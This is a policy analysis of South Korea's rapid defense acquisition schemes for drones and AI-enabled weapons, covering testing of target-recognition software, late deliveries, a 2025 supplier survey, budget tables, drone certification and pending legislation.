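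If target-recognition software makes no mistakes on 300 targets in a troop trial, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, by a standard statistical rule. That estimate applies only to targets and surroundings like those in the trial. A trial that runs from July to January, as the ground vehicle's did, includes no spring weather, and software that recognizes trucks on an open road may miss them under camouflage. Repeating the test in the same place would not reveal that weakness. If the developer then retrains the software on new data, the trial results are for an earlier version.

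Goussac and Boulanin say militaries should deal with these problems when they write their technical requirements, before they invite bids, and then specify in the contract what the supplier has to deliver and prove. They also recommend that governments publish acceptable error rates and testing protocols, and keep enough expertise to test suppliers' claims independently.

A rapid pilot project has no requirement that could set such standards, so the agreement between the institute and the company would have to set them. The standards matter more now that performance verification can replace formal testing. In the ground vehicle competition, DAPA and two experienced companies got into a dispute even over how to score speed and range, which are far easier to measure than the reliability of target recognition.

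Legal review is separate from testing, because a weapon that performs well can still be unlawful. SIPRI (2026) places both in the procurement phase. South Korea is a party to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to review whether new weapons would break international law. It also joined a 2023 declaration on responsible military AI (The Asia Business Daily, *46 Countries Including South Korea and the US Urge Responsible Use*). In 2024 it hosted a summit that produced a more practical "blueprint for action", which is not legally binding (Lee, *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*).

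A fast program can include a legal and ethical review. Products that companies develop or sell through Ukraine's state-run Brave1 program reportedly have to pass one, although Goussac and Boulanin found few details of how it works.

It is unconfirmed whether South Korea's published rules require a legal review before a rapid trial or new tests after a software update. The Ministry of National Defense's 2023 proposal for separate AI test methods does not require retesting. A project team that cannot find a binding rule could put one in its agreement. For example, the agreement could require the company to report every retraining of a target-recognition model and repeat the relevant tests before soldiers use the new version.

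## Why successful trials stall, and the remedies proposed

By December 2022, DAPA had selected 30 products for the rapid pilot purchase, and companies had missed the six-month delivery limit on 16 of them. The military had also declined to adopt five of 12 weapons, according to Yang's *DAPA Rapid Acquisition Project Ultimately Becomes a 'Delayed Project'*. Later totals and the share of trials that led to an order are unconfirmed. The budget roughly doubled between 2020 and 2024.

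### Late deliveries, rejections and missing orders

The 16 late projects had different problems. DAPA expected a new high-speed boat to take more than 12 months because it was difficult to manufacture, and Yang says the same of a field water purifier and a self-navigating mine-clearing device. The suicide drone and the small reconnaissance and strike drone were late because they did not meet the performance standards. Two years after DAPA announced the contracts, the military had still not received either.

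The five rejected weapons included a vertical-takeoff drone for coastal surveillance and a combined thermal and dot sight. The drone is probably the one that Korean Air supplied in 2020, though Yang does not name the maker. If so, its rejection helps explain why the military was testing coastal drones again in 2026.

Some rejections are a good sign in an experimental scheme, because if troops accepted everything, DAPA would probably be choosing products so likely to succeed that they didn't need a trial. Five rejections out of 12 is a tolerable rate, and a small trial is a cheap way to find out that a product doesn't suit the military.

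That defense does not apply to the late deliveries. The scheme was for finished products, and a company that needs more than six months to deliver one may not have finished it. An industry source told Yang that DAPA had selected companies without considering whether they could deliver. The thesis *A Study on the Development of Evaluation index for Rapid Acquisition Project* argues that the narrow selection criteria lower the success rate.

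Good trials that led to no order are the hardest to count. Seven of the 12 weapons were not rejected, but Seok and colleagues wrote three years later that few of the purchases had led to a requirement. 배 (2023) reported in *DEA를 활용한 신속시범획득 사업에 대한 운영 효율성 분석 연구* that some products had advanced to fielding, although people still disputed whether DAPA ran the scheme well. 배 compared projects by how much they achieved for their budget and development time, with soldiers' satisfaction among the measures. This kind of comparison can show which projects did better, but not whether the scheme as a whole was worth its cost.

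The older figures on delays are a poor guide to the current scheme, which gives companies two years to develop a prototype. The overall results of the scheme's projects are unconfirmed.

### What the 2025 survey found

Jang surveyed 58 people, most of them from industry, and 87.5 percent rated the rapid pilot project below its equivalents in leading countries. Slightly more, 91.1 percent, said the same of the rapid requirement route, though nobody is known to have used it.

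The most common complaint about the rapid pilot project, at 20.5 percent of answers, was that a successful prototype had no assured path to mass production. The next most common were too little attention to military needs at the start (14.6 percent), reliance on established defense contractors (12.3 percent), and the lack of a working mechanism for moving to full-scale acquisition (11.1 percent). The first and fourth complaints are almost the same, and together they make up nearly a third of the answers.

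Respondents also scored possible reforms out of five. A dedicated budget came first at 4.40, ahead of guaranteed purchases of successful prototypes by specific units at 4.22. Faster upgrades after the first delivery scored 4.06.

The survey is more useful for learning what suppliers want than for measuring how well the scheme works. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 58 people would give a margin of error of about nine percentage points on the 87.5 percent figure. Jang deliberately included companies from a government program for emerging defense firms, which would benefit directly from guaranteed orders. He also uses the results to argue for a new route he designed. Still, the main complaint matches what Seok and colleagues found from inside the institute that runs the scheme.

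### Requirements that come too late

Jang's proposed route would involve a military user from the first month. It has four stages:

1. Within 30 days, a unit describes a problem it needs to solve, without specifying the equipment. Officials check what the market offers and invite companies to respond.
2. Within 90 days, officials choose companies and sign contracts or agreements. Companies send a short proposal, typically within ten days, and the best ones present their ideas to a panel that includes soldiers who would use the product.
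3. Within two years, the company develops a prototype and tries it with an assigned unit, which gives feedback throughout. For AI systems, the military also shares data and supports the training of the model.
4. Between the second and fifth years, the unit that described the problem receives a minimum quantity. The company keeps improving the product and looks for larger orders.

The assigned unit is the best part of this design because at least one unit would have asked for a solution and helped shape it, unlike in the institute's rapid pilot projects.

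The model is less helpful for mass production. Jang lists ways to expand after the first delivery, including sales to the police and coast guard, partnerships with large contractors, and exports. But for large military orders, he relies on a formal requirement under the existing system. A company could complete all four stages in five years and then have to begin ordinary procurement.

Jang takes much of the design from the Defense Innovation Unit in the United States, which he says usually takes 12 to 24 months and has about 1 billion dollars a year. The South Korean scheme has 58 billion won, or about 40 million dollars, but the gap is small relative to total defense spending, since the United States spends roughly 20 times as much on defense as South Korea. The American office's freedom to write flexible contracts may be a more important difference than its budget.

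DAPA is working on its own law, provisionally titled the Advanced Defense Capability Acquisition Act. Jang says it would create a route for quickly fielding advanced commercial technology "within the next three years". It is unclear whether three years is the limit for each project or the deadline for setting up the route.

*"K방산 이대론 5년 내 저문다"..AI 무인화, 민관 협력 속도전* (김, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the ruling and opposition parties were jointly pursuing a bill to field advanced weapons sooner. The military would first deploy a minimum viable product, a basic working version. This would suit software and small drones, which companies can improve in months. But each important upgrade would need testing, and the military's test organizations were already short of staff when Choi and Byun interviewed them.

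### Money that takes too long to arrive

Besides doubling the threshold for a feasibility study to 100 billion won, the government plans to exempt more projects and use a fast track to cut the study from eight months to six. 손 reported in September 2026 that the government intended to amend the Defense Acquisition Program Act and its enforcement decree by the end of the year.

A project above the new threshold would save only two months, and the unmanned ground vehicle would have gained nothing, because its budget was already below the old threshold. Projects between 50 and 100 billion won would also lose an outside check on whether they are needed and affordable.

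The government has also proposed raising funding for drones and counter-drone systems from 369.1 billion won in 2026 to 601.5 billion in 2027. The table gives the main increases 손 reports, in billions of won.

| Area | 2026 | 2027 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Drone training | 35.8 | 88.2 |
| Strike drones | 14.8 | 47.9 |
| Counter-drone training and operational support | 0.3 | 39.3 |
| Detecting drones | 50.3 | 75.6 |
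| Jamming and intercepting drones | 43.0 | 91.6 |

Counter-drone work accounts for nearly half of the total increase, which is good news for companies developing interceptors. Makers of South Korean attack drones may gain much less. If the government counts the foreign suicide drones in its proposal as strike drones, they take up about four-fifths of the strike-drone budget. A product that passed its tests can also have its funding cut even when the total grows, as happened with the unmanned ground vehicle.

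### Orders too small to bring prices down

*앞으로 5년 동안 2조원 규모 공공수요 드론 시장 만든다* (정, 2026) reports that South Korea has about 600 drone manufacturers, most with annual sales of 170 million won or less. Many only assemble Chinese parts. Public agencies order a few drones at a time, each to its own specification, so the companies cannot justify investing in mass production. 손 reports that a South Korean drone costs about twice as much as a Chinese one of similar performance. The military cannot simply buy Chinese drones because it worries that foreign components could contain hidden access points.

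In June 2026 the government announced that it would create about 2 trillion won of public demand for drones over five years. It plans to divide the orders into trial, initial and follow-on quantities so that companies can anticipate demand. The total averages about 400 billion won a year, only slightly more than the 2026 drone and counter-drone budget. The two figures may not cover the same things, but the 2 trillion won may not all be new money.

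DAPA would combine orders from different ministries starting in 2027, under a plan described in *방사청, 드론·대드론 공공수요 통합획득 추진* (최, 2026). Agencies would send their needs to the Office for Government Policy Coordination, which would pass them to DAPA. DAPA would review the technology and identify the needs that one model could meet. A new national committee would make the final decision.

Agencies would have to loosen their requirements. Cho Jun-hyun, who leads DAPA's task force on joint buying, said combining orders is nearly impossible when each agency insists on exact specifications. An agency could instead describe a mission, such as patrolling five square kilometers for an hour, or give a range, such as a flight time of 20 to 40 minutes. For purchases, the agency's own acceptance inspection would replace a separate test and evaluation.

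Looser requirements make it easier to combine orders but harder to compare bids. Two drones might both meet a requirement to patrol five square kilometers, one in calm weather and the other in strong wind. DAPA would need to set the test conditions before inviting bids to avoid the kind of dispute that delayed the ground vehicle.

Joint buying would also exclude suicide drones and other products that need high security or perform a specialized function, so it would help makers of ordinary surveillance drones more than makers of attack drones. Because DAPA wants to buy large numbers of a few models, many of the 600 manufacturers could lose the small orders they have now.

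The military has a separate plan for more than 20,000 cheap expendable drones, including short-range reconnaissance drones and small suicide drones. An order of that size could lower prices more than any trial, but it could also require a feasibility study. If officials treated 20,000 drones as one project, it would need a study above 2.5 million won per drone with a 50-billion-won threshold, or above 5 million won per drone with a 100-billion-won threshold.

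### Certification and the Defense Drone Agency

The Ministry of National Defense wants to certify commercial drones in advance, following the American Blue UAS program, which keeps a list of drones approved for military use. A drone that met military standards could then go through procurement faster (Bahk, 2026, *Korea swaps drone command for smaller agency focused on development, procurement*). A company would no longer have to prove the same basic performance to every buyer.

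In July 2026 the Defense Agency for Technology and Quality announced the country's first three standards for military drones, according to 뉴스토마토's *군사용 드론 표준규격서 3종 제정…비행성능 시험방법 등 포함* (2026). One covers terms and classification, and the other two set out how to test multicopters of up to 25 kilograms in flight and in conditions such as heat, cold, dust, vibration and wind. The flight tests measure endurance and speed and check whether a drone can avoid obstacles and return safely in an emergency. These tests could catch some of the weaknesses that the selection process missed, but they do not show whether a drone is useful in combat.

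The government has also begun designating "innovation products" for defense to encourage the military to use more civilian technology. The first group, announced in November 2026, includes a mobile drone station, the newspaper Busan Ilbo reported.

The Defense Drone Agency began work on 1 November 2026. It replaced the Drone Operations Command, whose units and equipment are moving to the Army, Air Force and Marine Corps. The agency has 100 staff, down from about 280, and more than half are field-grade officers or above. It reviews overlapping requests from the services, works on common standards, and supports testing and certification.

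It cannot approve a requirement or buy anything, however, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff and DAPA keep those powers. Certification would therefore give the Joint Chiefs better evidence for a drone, but the drone would still need their approval and a budget.

오 (2026), in *드론본부가 '옥상옥' 되는 순간, 드론전은 진다*, warns that the agency could become a redundant layer. The worry is reasonable because a service's request now goes through one more review. The agency could still save time if it settled disagreements between the services before their requests reached the Joint Chiefs. The time from a service's request to the Joint Chiefs' decision would be a good measure of whether it does.

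Shin Jong-woo, secretary-general of the Korea Defense and Security Forum, told Bahk that moving drone operations to the services made sense, but he doubted that procurement would keep up. He said it takes too long and the military keeps trying to fit drones with expensive systems. If he is right about the expensive systems, certification and joint buying will make drones cheap enough to lose in large numbers only if the military also accepts simpler ones.

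Faster approval also depends on having products that work, and the evidence is mixed. 김 reports that Korean Air flew 22 drones together without a collision at a ministry drone event. Drones reportedly crashed at the ministry's demonstration in September 2026, but the models and causes are unconfirmed. Pilot error or radio interference could cause such a crash as easily as an immature design. The coastal and rifle-firing drones that fell short in the 2026 purchase tests are stronger evidence that some South Korean products are not ready.

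### Where the bills stand

One reform, moving the preliminary study to an earlier stage, is already law. The Ministry of National Defense dates the amendment to December 2025. None of the proposals below is confirmed to have passed.

| Proposal | What it would change | Latest confirmed status |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced Defense Capability Acquisition Act | A new route for advanced commercial technology, with repeated testing and feedback | DAPA planned it as of June 2026 |
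| Cross-party bill on advanced weapons | Fielding a basic version first | The parties were pursuing it in October 2026 |
| Drone rapid acquisition law | Faster acquisition of drones | The ministry was still pursuing it in November 2026 |
| Drone Act amendment | A national committee to approve joint purchases | The government planned it as of June 2026 |
| Changes to the feasibility study | A 100-billion-won threshold and a six-month study | The government aimed to make them by the end of 2026 |
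| Defense AI law | Details unconfirmed | The ministry aimed to enact it by the end of 2026 |

The drone law and the advanced capabilities law are most likely separate proposals. According to 최, Cho said on 23 June 2026 that DAPA would use an "advanced" law to speed up development. Three days later, the Ministry of National Defense was pursuing a law specifically on the rapid acquisition of drones. The two have different sponsors and scopes, although the government could still merge them. The cross-party bill may well be the advanced capabilities law described differently, since both would have the military deploy new technology early and keep improving it.

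A company planning a project now is safer assuming that the existing rules will apply. A new law would also need an enforcement decree and a budget before DAPA could sign contracts under it, and it might not cover projects that had already started.
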